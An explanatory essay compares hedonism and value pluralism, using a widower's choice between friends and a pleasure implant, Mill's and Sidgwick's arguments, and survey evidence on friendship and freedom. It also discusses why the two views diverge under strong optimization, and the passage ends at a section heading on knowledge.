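# How hedonism and pluralism about value agree in ordinary life and diverge under strong optimization

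## What do hedonists and pluralists disagree about?

Hedonism is the view that pleasure alone is good in itself and pain alone is bad in itself. Pluralism is the view that several things are good in themselves, such as pleasure, friendship, knowledge and freedom. Philosophers have argued about this since ancient Greece, but the argument has usually made little difference to practical advice, because friendship, knowledge and freedom are also among the main sources of pleasure.

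Suppose a widower has moved to a new town where he knows nobody. A hedonist and a pluralist would both tell him to join the local choir and make friends. Both expect the company to make his evenings pleasant, but only the pluralist thinks that having friends is also good in its own right.

Suppose that someone offers him an implant instead. It would give him as much pleasure as the friends would have, for as long and with no side effects, while he goes on living alone. Suppose also that nobody in the choir would miss him, since otherwise a hedonist would have to count their pleasure too. The hedonist has to say that the implant is as good as the friends. A pluralist who counts friendship as a good will say that the man has missed out on something, however well he feels. If the implant gave him slightly more pleasure than the friends, the hedonist would have to recommend it.

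### Good in itself, and good as a means

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about. Heathwood's *Hedonism* (2013) uses the standard example of medicine, which is good to take only because of the health that may follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a way to find intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Someone might say that helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that this is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that is what the person answering takes to be good in itself.

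A hedonist thinks that every such chain of reasons, followed honestly, ends in pleasure or relief from pain. A pluralist thinks some chains can stop earlier, for example at friendship or at understanding how something works.

The same thing can have both intrinsic and instrumental value. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but may be useful if it teaches a child to keep away from the dog. Pluralists think friendship is good both in itself and as a means to pleasure, so they can accept everything a hedonist says about how much pleasure friends bring. As Heathwood sets it out, hedonism is the view that all pleasures are intrinsically good and that nothing else is. Pluralists deny the second claim. Some critics also attack the first, usually with the example of a murderer who enjoys his work, but a pluralist can accept that even his pleasure is good in itself.

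Pluralists don't agree among themselves about what belongs on the list. One of the longest lists, by the philosopher William Frankena, runs from life, health and truth through love, beauty and freedom to adventure and a good reputation. Others want only a few very general values. They are all pluralists because they believe that the items do not reduce to one another or to some single value behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes this from a weaker position, on which people weigh many values when they choose, but those values all matter because they contribute to one more basic value. A hedonist can hold the weaker position. Others may find her hard to tell from a pluralist, because she can care about liberty, friendship and knowledge in daily life and argue about how to balance them, while believing that they count only for the pleasure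 they yield.

Most philosophers who have written about what is good in itself have not been hedonists, according to the encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value. Blum (2023) reports that monism, the belief in a single fundamental value, dominated the history of philosophy but now has only a few defenders. These claims are compatible, because a monist's single value need not be pleasure, but neither does much to settle the disagreement between hedonists and pluralists.

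Hedonism is a view about what is good. It does not entail that people pursue only pleasure, a psychological claim that most hedonists today reject. Hedonists also value the pleasures of solving a problem or helping a friend, and tend to think these more worth pursuing than the pleasures of food, drink and sex because they last longer and have no unpleasant aftereffects. Hedonists need not advise people to aim at pleasure, since, as Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics*, people who think only about their own happiness tend to end up with less of it.

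### Good for someone, and good for the world

"Good" can mean good for a particular person, which is usually called well-being, or it can mean that something makes the world better. Most of the time, when a person's life improves, the world also becomes slightly better. But if someone profits from a crime, his life may go better for him, while many people would deny that the world has improved.

So hedonists and pluralists have two disputes, and someone can side with the hedonists in one and the pluralists in the other. The hedonist's case is stronger when the question is about well-being. Heathwood considers a person who has the goods on the pluralist's list but enjoys none of them. Her friends bore her, and her knowledge doesn't interest her. It is hard to insist that these things benefit her. Many philosophers conclude that nothing can benefit a person unless it engages her in some way.

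That conclusion doesn't establish hedonism, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a hybrid view, on which friendship and knowledge benefit people independently of the pleasure they bring, but only people who enjoy or want them. Someone who holds this view can agree that the bored woman gains nothing from her friends and still say that the widower is better off with friends whose company he enjoys than with an implant that gives him the same amount of pleasure and no company. The bored woman's case shows at most that enjoyment is necessary for a benefit, so it leaves open whether enjoyment alone, such as the implant provides, is enough.

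The hedonist has no argument of this kind about the value of the world, because a universe can't be bored or engaged. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, imagined two universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second it is the reverse. A hedonist about the value of the world has to call the two equally good. Ross thought that very few people would hesitate to prefer the first, and he added justice to his list of goods for that reason.

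G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) is the classic attack on hedonism, rejected the distinction between "good for me" and "good". He argued that when I call a pleasure good for me, I can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that I have it. Most later writers have kept the distinction, and both sides of it matter once people can redesign lives on a large scale. A person deciding whether to accept an implant needs a view about well-being, and a civilisation deciding what to fill a galaxy with also needs a view about what makes a world good.

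Besides hedonism and pluralist "objective list" views, the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) lists a further family of theories, which hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want.

### What pleasure is

If pleasure is the only good, or even one of several, it matters what pleasure is. Eating chocolate, finishing a proof and watching one's daughter graduate are all pleasant, but they don't obviously have much else in common. Philosophers have given two main accounts of what makes them all pleasant.

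On the felt-quality account, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. The pleasure of a cup of coffee is in how it feels to enjoy it. On the attitudinal account, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it likes it, wants it or otherwise favours it. The coffee drinker's pleasure consists in her being glad of the taste, whatever it is like.

Sidgwick raised the main objection to the felt-quality account. He examined his own enjoyments, both refined intellectual ones and coarse bodily ones, and could find no single quality common to all of them. In reply, Roger Crisp compares pleasantness with colour, since red and blue look nothing alike but are both colours. Another reply is that pleasantness is one part of a pleasant experience. The smell of sea air and the warmth of the sun on one's back are different sensations, but each may come with the same added pleasantness,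 which people easily overlook because they attend to the smell and the warmth.

The attitudinal account has a problem too, which Pallies and Dietz describe in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*. They imagine Amy, who has a wonderful day at an amusement park, and Twin Amy, whose conscious experience that day is exactly the same. Suppose that liking an experience is just being disposed to prolong it, and that this disposition has no feel of its own. Then Twin Amy could lack the disposition, or even be disposed to end each experience, and the account would imply that her day was joyless or even miserable, although it felt no different from Amy's. Pallies and Dietz find this very hard to make sense of, and it is hard to disagree. An attitudinal theorist can avoid this implication by saying that liking always has some characteristic feel. But that weakens the main reason for leaving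 the felt-quality account, which was the complaint that pleasures have no feeling in common.

Lin, in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* (2020), suggests accepting both accounts. Pleasures would be pleasures because of the subject's favourable attitudes, and those attitudes would themselves feel a certain way. This would resolve the problem of the twins, but philosophers still dispute whether such a common feeling exists.

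The choice between the accounts affects hedonism in at least two ways. First, it affects whether hedonism fits the idea that whatever benefits a person must engage her. If pleasure is a bare feeling, a person could in principle have it and be indifferent to it, and the hedonist would have to say that it still made her life better. That looks no more plausible than the pluralist's claim about the woman whose friends bore her. The problem does not arise if pleasure is a kind of liking.

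The other concerns what someone would have to build to produce pleasure. The widower's implant only has to cause a feeling on the felt-quality account, but on the attitudinal account it has to make him like something. According to one version, which Heathwood has defended elsewhere, being pleased that something is so means wanting it to be so and believing that it is. An implant that made the widower pleased about having friends would then have to make him believe, falsely, that he had some. An implant could avoid the false belief by making him pleased about something he does have, such as his wallpaper. Either way, the implant has to work on a mind that can want and believe things, and such a mind may be much more elaborate than the simplest thing that could have a pleasant feeling.

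### Agreeing about options without agreeing about value

Two people can rank all the available options in the same order and still disagree about what makes them valuable. In an example with invented numbers, the hedonist scores the widower's options by pleasure alone, while the pluralist adds a score for pleasure to a score for friendship.

| Option | Pleasure | Friendship | Hedonist's total | Pluralist's total |
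|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Join the choir | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Move back near old friends | 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Accept a strong implant and live alone | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If we leave out the last row, the hedonist and the pluralist both rank moving back first, the choir second and staying at home last. In these three rows the friendship score is always the pleasure score minus 2, so if P is the pleasure score, the pluralist's total is P + (P − 2), or 2P − 2, which rises whenever P does. If each goes by the average score, they also agree about gambles, such as a coin toss between moving back and staying at home, because the option with the higher average P also has the higher average 2P − 2. An observer therefore couldn't tell from their choices among these three options which of them was the hedonist.

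The hedonist and the pluralist disagree about the last row. The hedonist ranks the implant first, and the pluralist ranks it third, behind the choir. Their values haven't changed. The hedonist never valued friendship for itself, but this made no difference to the earlier rankings because no earlier option offered more pleasure with less friendship.

Hedonists and pluralists can still agree when the numbers are less tidy, as long as a person's options with more pleasure always have at least as much friendship, and options with equal pleasure have equal friendship. Whether this holds depends on which options are available, and those can change while everybody's values stay the same.

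Moore made the logical point in 1903, in the chapter of *Principia Ethica* called *Hedonism*, when discussing whether the good is pleasure or the consciousness of pleasure. He allowed that if we could never get one without the other, it would make no practical difference which we aimed at, but he said this would not settle which is good in itself. Likewise, if we could never get pleasure without friendship or friendship without pleasure, that would not settle which of them is good in itself.

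Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how a future that avoids catastrophe could still lose most of its possible value, applies this to the long run. It grants that the main theories of well-being now give fairly similar advice about how to improve people's lives, but calls this a contingent fact about our world. Money, education and health help people on almost any theory. A civilisation able to design new kinds of beings could also make "happiness machines", which live in bliss without friendship or knowledge. On a pluralist view, it might then lose nearly everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a civilisation of striving, accomplished and affectionate people might be an enormous waste of resources that could have gone into the machines.

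Choices of that kind arise from strong optimization, which is a search over a very wide range of possible arrangements for the one that scores highest on a stated goal. A friend advising the widower thinks of three or four things that people already do and picks the best one for him. A strong optimizer with the goal of making him feel as good as possible would consider changes to his surroundings, his body and his brain, including arrangements that nobody has ever tried.

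Some of those arrangements would produce pleasure directly, without the activities and relationships that usually cause it. The widower's implant is a modest example, since the widower still exists. The most extreme is hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of resources.

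## How did Mill and Sidgwick explain the value of friendship, knowledge and freedom?

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) and the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) were utilitarians who believed that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that everyone's pleasure matters equally. They had to answer the objection that in ordinary life people seem to want virtue, knowledge and freedom for their own sakes and not just for the pleasure these bring. Mill tried to show that a person who wants virtue for its own sake still wants nothing but happiness. Sidgwick thought this was false. He argued that people who reflect calmly will judge virtue, knowledge and freedom to be good only because of the happiness they bring.

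### How money and virtue become part of happiness

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense, but there can be evidence for one. He said that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Everyone desires his own happiness, he argued, so happiness is a good. An obvious objection is that "desirable" means worth desiring, not able to be desired. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), Mill didn't think that being worth desiring followed logically from being desired. He appealed to what people treat as an end when they reflect because he thought there was no other evidence.

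So far Mill has shown at most that happiness is one good among others. By his own standard he also has to show that people never desire anything else, but they seem to. He admits that they desire virtue "no less really than pleasure and the absence of pain". He adds that utilitarians should welcome this, because a mind that loves virtue for its own sake is in the state most helpful to the general happiness.

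Mill answers that something can start as a means to happiness and become a part of it. His main example is money, which is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is wanted only for what it will buy. But people come to associate money with everything they enjoy, until the thought of having it pleases them directly. In some people the wish to own money outgrows the wish to spend it, and keeps growing when they have lost interest in most of what it could buy. Mill says that such a person now wants money as a part of happiness rather than as a means to it, since having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. Mill explains the desire for power and fame in the same way, except that these seem somewhat pleasant from the start.

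Mill thought the love of virtue develops in the same way. People first behave well because it brings them pleasure and especially because it protects them from pain. Eventually some of them enjoy being good, and feel bad when they fall short, without any thought of reward. Loving money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others, whereas loving virtue makes them more beneficial to others than anything else does. Mill concluded that utilitarians should tolerate the love of money until it does more harm than good, but should cultivate the love of virtue "up to the greatest strength possible".

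Mill concludes that people desire things only as means to happiness or as parts of it, and that only happiness is desirable as an end. His argument depends on the psychological claim that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". He allows that a person of settled character may, from habit, go on doing right with no thought of pleasure, even when it is painful. But he calls this will rather than desire, and says it is good only as a means.

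The chapter doesn't discuss friendship, but Mill wrote about something close to it in a note to an essay on the philosopher William Whewell. In the note, which Nicholas Sturgeon quotes in *Mill's Hedonism* (2010), Mill explains that people can want someone else's good unselfishly once they have "learnt to find pleasure in it". The widower may join the choir just to get out of the house. A year later he is delighted when the tenor next to him recovers from an operation, though he gains nothing else by it. On Mill's account, the tenor's recovery has become part of the widower's happiness.

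The comparison with money is awkward for Mill, though. Most people think that a miser is mistaken about what matters and that a man who cares about his friends isn't. But as Sturgeon points out, Mill describes the same blind process in both cases. Mill explains why utilitarians should prefer people to love virtue rather than money, but not why coming to love virtue is any more reasonable. A pluralist can say that the friend, unlike the miser, has learned to appreciate something good. A hedonist has to say that both men are attached to something with no value of its own, and that one attachment happens to have better effects.

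### What a hedonist can mean by "part of happiness"

Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and it is hard to see how money could be part of either. Moore mocked the idea in *Principia Ethica*, asking whether Mill believed that the actual coins were in his mind and were part of his pleasant feelings. His serious objection was that Mill had blurred the distinction between means and ends, which hedonists need. Sturgeon thinks the joke is unfair, since a miser wants to possess the coins, but he agrees that this leaves unexplained how possessing something can be part of anyone's pleasure.

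Mill's account of virtue seems to face a dilemma. If virtue is a component of happiness, then happiness is more than pleasure and Mill is no longer a hedonist. If virtue is only a source of pleasure, then it looks like a means, and he hasn't explained how anyone could want it for itself.

Sidgwick thought that Mill only meant "source" when he called something a "part" of happiness. In a footnote, he called this "a mere looseness of phraseology", forgivable in a book for the general public, and noted that Mill used "sources of pleasure" as an alternative in the same passage. According to Sidgwick, Mill was really distinguishing someone who values money only for what it will buy from a miser who gets pleasure from merely knowing he has it.

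Sturgeon reads Mill the same way but denies that the distinction is only verbal. Suppose one member of the choir visits a sick friend so that she will visit him when he is ill, and another visits because he loves to see her cheer up. Even if both men ultimately want their own pleasure, the second takes pleasure in her good and isn't calculating what he will get out of it. Sturgeon thinks it fair to call that unselfish. But he reports that Roger Crisp finds Mill's talk of desiring virtue for its own sake quite loose, and that T. H. Irwin says whatever has pleasure "inherent in it" is still, strictly speaking, a means to pleasure.

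John Skorupski offers another defence in a review of David Brink's *Mill's Progressive Principles*. A man who walks the hills because he enjoys it, and not only for his health, for example, has made walking part of his happiness. Skorupski's article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a generous person takes pleasure in the prospect of giving, not in the prospect of getting pleasure. So she wants to give, whereas on Sturgeon's reading Mill has to say that, strictly, she wants the pleasure. Brink's reading moves Mill much further from hedonism. He takes Mill to believe that happiness consists at least partly in using one's human capacities well, and that people enjoy doing so because they see that it is valuable. Skorupski replies that Mill can be a consistent hedonist, for whom using those capacities is desirable because of the enjoyment it gives.

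Suppose the other singers come to find the widower tedious and only pretend to like him, but he never learns this and his evenings are as pleasant as before. If friendship itself were part of his happiness, he would have lost some of his happiness without noticing. A hedonist can't accept this, so she has to say that the part of his happiness was his pleasure in what he took to be friendship, not the friendship itself. If "part" is understood this way, Mill can explain how people come to love their friends without thinking about what they get from them, but he can't give friendship any intrinsic value.

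### Why Sidgwick rejected Mill's psychology

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) treats Sidgwick's main book, published in 1874, as in many ways the culmination of the utilitarian tradition of Bentham and the Mills. But Sidgwick dropped the psychology usually associated with that tradition.

In the *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argues that many of our desires are not for pleasure. A hungry man wants food. He may also want the pleasure of eating, but that is a separate desire and can make him act differently, as when a gourmand deliberately works up an appetite. Sidgwick also suspected that Mill's central claim, that people desire what they find pleasant, was empty. If "pleasant" only means attractive to the will, the claim is true by definition and observation can't test it. If it means a kind of feeling, the claim can be tested, but Sidgwick's own observation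 went against it.

Sidgwick found no evidence that all our desires grow out of an original desire for pleasure. In the *Methods of Ethics*, he says that children seem, if anything, to think less about pleasure than adults do and to go more directly for the things they want. He also didn't think the origin of our desires would matter to ethics, because even if everybody began life wanting only pleasure, it wouldn't follow that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting now. He was just as doubtful about arguing from adult desires, and flatly denied that any "cogent inference" leads from what people actually seek to what they ought to seek.

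Sidgwick's hedonism is therefore easier to defend in one respect. Mill's argument fails if even one scholar wants to know the truth without seeking pleasure in any sense. Sidgwick can admit that many such scholars exist and ask whether they would still think the truth worth having if it did nobody any good. But he can't use their desires as evidence for hedonism, as Mill did, so he has to rely on their considered judgments.

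### Judgments in a cool hour

Sidgwick gives a fairly sympathetic account of the view he opposes. In the *Methods of Ethics*, he describes one man who would rather know a painful truth than half believe a comfortable fiction, and another who prefers freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude. Neither man need expect his choice to make him feel better. If the first man later found out that his belief had been false, he would think he had chosen wrongly, even though this wouldn't change how he had felt at the time. So he must have wanted his mind to be related in a certain way to the facts, rather than to have a certain feeling. Sidgwick calls this an objective relation, and a pluralist would say that such relations are good in themselves.

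In the next section of the *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asks readers to think about these relations apart from all the feelings that accompany or result from them. It then seems clear to him that the relations are not good in themselves, any more than material objects are when nobody is conscious of them. He says that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, we can justify caring about truth or freedom only by what they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings.

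Sidgwick had prepared for this much earlier in the *Methods of Ethics*, where he remarked that no one would think it rational to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever contemplate it. Many pluralists would agree. But even if beauty is worth nothing without a spectator, seeing it might be worth more than the pleasure of seeing it. The argument about the woman whose friends bored her had the same gap. Sidgwick's appeal to what we judge in "a cool hour" can persuade only people who reach his answer when they reflect calmly, and he admits that "several cultivated persons" regularly judge knowledge and art to be ends apart from the pleasure they give.

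### Do people praise these goods in proportion to the pleasure they bring?

Since private reflection might not convince everyone, Sidgwick also appeals to common sense, by which he means the judgments most people make. Beauty, freedom, knowledge and virtue all produce pleasure in various ways, and he claims that people commend them roughly in proportion to how much pleasure they produce. He doesn't think this can be a complete proof.

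For beauty, Sidgwick says only that the claim is obviously true. He says it would be paradoxical to expect people to go on valuing any degree of freedom if they were certain that it did nothing for the general happiness. The man who chose freedom and poverty isn't a clear counterexample, because he gave up only his own comfort, and his admirers may believe that free people are happier on the whole. But it is hard to know what people would think if they had the certainty Sidgwick asks for, since almost nobody who cares about freedom has ever had it.

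Sidgwick's most detailed argument concerns knowledge. People are most impressed by science when it has proved useful, but they also respect research with no visible use. Sidgwick replies that useless knowledge has often turned out to be useful later, sometimes in a remote field. Scientists also enjoy satisfying their curiosity, which harms nobody, and the habits of mind that produce useless results today will probably produce useful ones at some point. When a line of research seems to offer very little of these benefits, people start to complain about wasted effort. He adds that both sides in the then-recent controversy over vivisection had generally argued in openly utilitarian terms. However, his argument allows for so many indirect benefits that it is hard to think of a respected science that could have counted against him.

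Virtue is a difficult case because people hardly ever ask whether there can be too much of it. Sidgwick thinks there can. In rare cases people have cultivated virtue so fanatically that they neglected other things on which happiness depends, and he expects most readers to agree that the general happiness should then decide how far to go. Mill had mentioned no such limit when he called for people to love virtue as strongly as possible. A pluralist can also agree with Sidgwick about the fanatics, because if happiness is one of several goods, a large loss of happiness can outweigh a gain in virtue, even though virtue is good in itself. Moore later attacked the whole argument on the ground that pleasure might be a reliable guide to what is good without being the only good.

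### Why do people still resist hedonism?

Sidgwick admits that most people dislike the idea that pleasure is the only ultimate end. This is a problem for him because he has just appealed to what most people think, so he offers four explanations for their dislike.

Sidgwick thinks people resist the view that pleasure is the only ultimate good partly because the word "pleasure" makes them think of the coarser kinds. He uses it for any state of consciousness that one would want to keep or to have again. The word also reminds people of pleasures that lead to greater pain or the loss of better pleasures, and they are reluctant to call these good at all.

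People have also noticed that those who think only about their own pleasure tend to be less happy. They reasonably conclude that one shouldn't always aim at pleasure, and this can easily turn into the belief that pleasure isn't the only thing worth having.

Sidgwick also thinks that people mistake hedonism for selfishness. When they hear that happiness is the sole good, they imagine each person pursuing his own happiness while ignoring or even sacrificing everyone else's. He objects to such selfishness as much as they do. He adds that one person's happiness is a narrow, brief and insecure thing to live for, while the happiness of all sentient beings, present and future, is vast enough to satisfy the imagination.

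Finally, even people who care about everyone's happiness produce more of it if they don't aim at it all the time. They work better with more limited goals, and to be fully happy themselves they need to be interested in something besides anyone's happiness.

Sidgwick claims that these considerations can fully account for the resistance. If he is right, most of the resistance should disappear when hedonists explain their view properly. But a reader could understand pleasure in the broad sense, count everyone's pleasure equally, agree that people shouldn't chase it, and still think that the widower whose friends are only pretending has lost something. None of the four explanations would apply to her.

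### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism that people who aim only at pleasure get less of it. In the *Methods of Ethics*, he writes that "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim". Mill had noticed this too, and the Wikipedia article *Paradox of hedonism* quotes him as saying that the only happy people are those who "have their minds fixed on some object other than their own happiness".

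Sidgwick explains how this works in a game. Before it begins, an ordinary player wants the excitement of the contest and doesn't care about winning. But to get the excitement he has to start wanting to win, and the more he wants it, the more he enjoys both the struggle and the victory. A player who kept his mind on how much fun he was having would never be properly absorbed. Similarly, really curious people enjoy study most, and artists at work have to forget about pleasure to feel it. The pleasures of kindness depend on wanting other people to do well for their own sakes. If the widower judged every rehearsal by how much it had cheered him up, he would probably make few friends and be no happier.

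Some of Sidgwick's opponents took facts like these to show that the pursuit of pleasure defeats itself. He answers later in the *Methods of Ethics* that it is only "self-limiting". People who want to be happy have to put this aim out of their minds much of the time. He doesn't think this is difficult, because people constantly forget why they first wanted something, as they do whenever they play a game. Even a man who at first cared only about his own pleasure could acquire other interests, because people usually come to care about whatever they put effort into. Sidgwick also thinks that much of our happiness comes from knowing that we have lasting sources of pleasure, among which he lists family, friends and knowledge. He concedes that someone who always keeps his own happiness as his highest aim will never know the special joy of complete self-sacrifice, but he thinks that few people ever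 do.

When Sidgwick turns from one person's happiness to everyone's, he concludes that hedonists should want people to pursue virtue, truth, freedom and beauty for their own sakes, because people become happier both by attaining these things and by pursuing them disinterestedly. He calls this pursuit "indirectly and secondarily, though not primarily and absolutely, rational". A mathematician should care about theorems and needn't think about pleasure while she works. But Sidgwick thinks the share of her life, or of public money, that should go into mathematics depends on how much happiness mathematics produces compared with other pursuits.

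This explanation depends on how human minds happen to work. Sidgwick observed that the paradox of hedonism hardly shows up in passive bodily pleasures. People can enjoy a hot bath, for example, without loving hot water for its own sake. If every pleasure were that easy to get, a hedonist would have much less reason to want people to love truth or freedom for its own sake.

### The demand for a common standard

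Sidgwick challenges anyone who rejects his view to offer another way of weighing goods. People have to choose between truth and beauty, or between freedom and some ideal form of society. They also have to decide how far to pursue any of these when doing so will cause pain to humans or animals, or deprive them of pleasures. Unless pluralists are willing to say that happiness is worthless, they need a common standard for weighing their other goods against one another and against happiness. In the *Methods of Ethics* Sidgwick says that he has not found a systematic answer that deserves serious consideration and can't construct one, so he accepts utilitarianism.

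A pluralist can reply that the convenience of a single standard is no reason to believe in one. A judge may have to weigh fairness against mercy without a formula, and hardly anyone infers that only one of them matters. Hedonists also face difficult comparisons, since it isn't obvious how to compare a scholar's quiet satisfaction with a footballer's elation. These replies weaken Sidgwick's inference to hedonism, but they don't show how much friendship is worth.

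A pluralist can often rank options without knowing how much friendship is worth relative to pleasure. The invented scores for the widower treated a point of friendship as equal to a point of pleasure. Suppose instead that a point of friendship is worth w points of pleasure. Staying at home then scores 2, joining the choir scores 6 + 4w, and moving back near his old friends scores 8 + 6w. The order is the same for every positive w, so a pluralist who doesn't know w can still advise him to move back, or to join the choir if he can't move.

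The implant scores 9 whatever w is. It beats the choir if w is less than 3/4, and it beats moving back if w is less than 1/6. A pluralist who wants to advise the widower about the implant has to say something about how large w is, which is the kind of answer Sidgwick was asking for.

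## How close is the agreement in ordinary life, and does it support hedonism?

Sidgwick claimed that people praise beauty, freedom, knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the pleasure these produce. Testing this would require measuring both how highly people praise each good and how much pleasure it produces. The large studies measure only the pleasure, so they can't show that praise is proportional to it. But they can show whether people who have friends, freedom or knowledge feel better than people who lack them, and by how much. If people with these goods felt no better, that would be strong evidence against Sidgwick's claim.

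### Feeling good and judging that one's life is good

In surveys, "happiness" can mean either a life evaluation, which is a judgment about one's life as a whole, or affect, which means moods and emotions. For the Gallup World Poll, which typically interviews about 1,000 people a year in each country, respondents evaluate their lives by imagining a ladder with their worst possible life at 0 and their best possible life at 10, and saying where they stand. To measure affect, interviewers ask whether they laughed, enjoyed themselves, worried or felt sad during much of the previous day. Researchers who use experience sampling measure affect closer to the moment by asking people on their phones, several times a day, how they feel.

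For a hedonist, a life evaluation matters only as a sign or cause of feelings, so the evidence about affect is more important here. Life evaluations and affect can differ. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin et al., 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compared national averages from 155 countries. People in richer countries placed themselves higher on the ladder but reported no more positive emotion than people in otherwise similar poorer countries.

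Paid work shows the same split. *Are you happy while you work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) uses more than a million reports that tens of thousands of people in the UK made through a phone app called Mappiness. According to the LSE's summary of the study, people think well of their work when they reflect on the meaning and value of their lives, but they are less happy while doing it, even if they are doing something pleasant at the same time.

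### Friendship and company

The Gallup poll asks people whether they have relatives or friends they can count on in trouble. If two countries are alike in income, health, sense of freedom, generosity and corruption, but ten percentage points more people say yes in one of them, Helliwell and colleagues estimate that it will score about 0.28 points higher on the life evaluation ladder. Its positive emotion score will be about 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three more yes answers for every hundred questions about laughter, enjoyment and the like. Its negative emotion score will be lower by about the same amount. Together, the six factors explain about 76% of the variation in life evaluations, but only 43% of the variation in positive emotion.

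Experience sampling compares the same person at different moments. In *Why Being Social and Active Boosts Psychological Wellbeing*, Sun, Teulings and Sauter (2025) prompted 106 young adults five times a day for 15 days and asked how intense their strongest emotion had been, from 0 to 100. The average was 70.4 when they were with someone face to face, 67.9 when in touch by phone or online, and 64.8 when not interacting with anyone. After allowing for differences between people, the researchers put the advantage of face-to-face company at 3.7 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would normally call small. They dropped the 1,118 reports, out of 7,110, in which the strongest emotion was negative, so a bad quarrel with a friend would usually have been left out of the comparison.

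Goldman and Moorman (2024), in *Happiness Loves Company?*, found something similar in 15,379 reports from 378 older adults in Chicago. Participants felt more positive with a companion than alone, and they also felt better when other people were nearby, whether or not they had a companion with them. So the widower could get some of the pleasure of company by sitting in a busy café. Since nobody there is his friend, this somewhat weakens these studies as evidence about friendship.

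Other studies found a weaker connection. *Predictors of affect across social contexts*, which pooled several diary studies, found that how long people spent in company each day made no substantial difference to how they felt that day. After talking to someone face to face, they had more excited positive feelings and fewer calm ones. In *Alone in a Crowd*, people who weren't feeling lonely were better off in company. But loneliness went with lower well-being, especially when others were present, so lonely people gained less from company.

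None of these comparisons shows that company causes pleasure. Some people may have a temperament that makes them both cheerful and sociable. Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020) cite a combined estimate of 0.44 for the correlation between extraversion and positive affect, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and note that relatively few experiments had examined the link. Mood also affects whether people seek company. *Happiness and Social Behavior* reports, from a month of data on more than 30,000 people, that people tend to turn to pleasant company when they feel bad. A critic reanalysed the data with different statistical controls and found that happy people were more likely to be with others a few hours later. The original researchers agreed that the answer depends on the controls.

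Experiments can avoid this problem. Elizabeth Dunn and her graduate student Dunigan Folk reviewed experiments whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance, which Dunn told Scientific American stops them from choosing their analysis after seeing the results. Folk and Dunn found little support for many popular ways of becoming happier, such as random acts of kindness, but concluded that being more sociable may work reliably. They were more cautious in an earlier review, described in Nautilus' *Bummer Popular Happiness Strategies Are a Bust*, where they warned that researchers who found no benefit might not have published.

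Company probably causes some pleasure. But the experiments on this typically ask people to chat with strangers or act more outgoing for a while. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a twenty-year friendship, which is closer to what a pluralist has in mind.

### Freedom

The Gallup poll also asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Of the six factors that Helliwell and colleagues consider, satisfaction with freedom has the largest coefficient for positive emotion. When the share of people satisfied with their freedom is ten percentage points higher, a country's positive emotion score is about 0.04 higher and its life evaluation is about 0.15 higher. When the researchers added emotions to their model of life evaluations, the estimated contribution of freedom fell by more than half. They infer that freedom improves people's evaluations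 of their lives largely by giving them more positive emotion.

That result seems to support hedonism, but the researchers urge caution. Causes may run in both directions, since happier people may feel freer. Being satisfied with one's freedom is also partly a feeling, and a cheerful person is likely to be satisfied with most things. To check whether using the same respondents for both sets of questions had distorted their results, the researchers randomly split each country's respondents and predicted one half's life evaluations from the other half's answers. The estimates fell by less than 6%. This rules out a good deal of distortion from individual moods, but not from anything that affects a whole country. The researchers report this check only for life evaluations.

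Psychologists who study individuals usually measure autonomy, meaning a sense that one's actions are one's own choice. Stanley, Schutte and Phillips (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship between Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction*, combined 16 samples with about 7,300 people in total. Autonomy had a correlation of 0.39 with positive affect and −0.30 with negative affect, and the figures were the same for relatedness, the sense of being supported by and connected to other people. Results varied a lot between samples, and every study measured autonomy and feelings at the same time, so we can't tell from them which came first. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024), using 881 samples and 443,556 people, found that people whose autonomy and relationships are supported by others have much higher subjective well-being, which is a broader outcome than felt pleasure.

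These studies don't measure political freedom. A contented subject of a kindly dictator could say he is satisfied with his freedom, and a citizen with every legal right but no money could say he isn't. The man who preferred freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude wanted to be free, which is different from feeling free. The data also don't show whether political freedom makes people feel better, apart from any effect of prosperity and safety.

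### Knowledge

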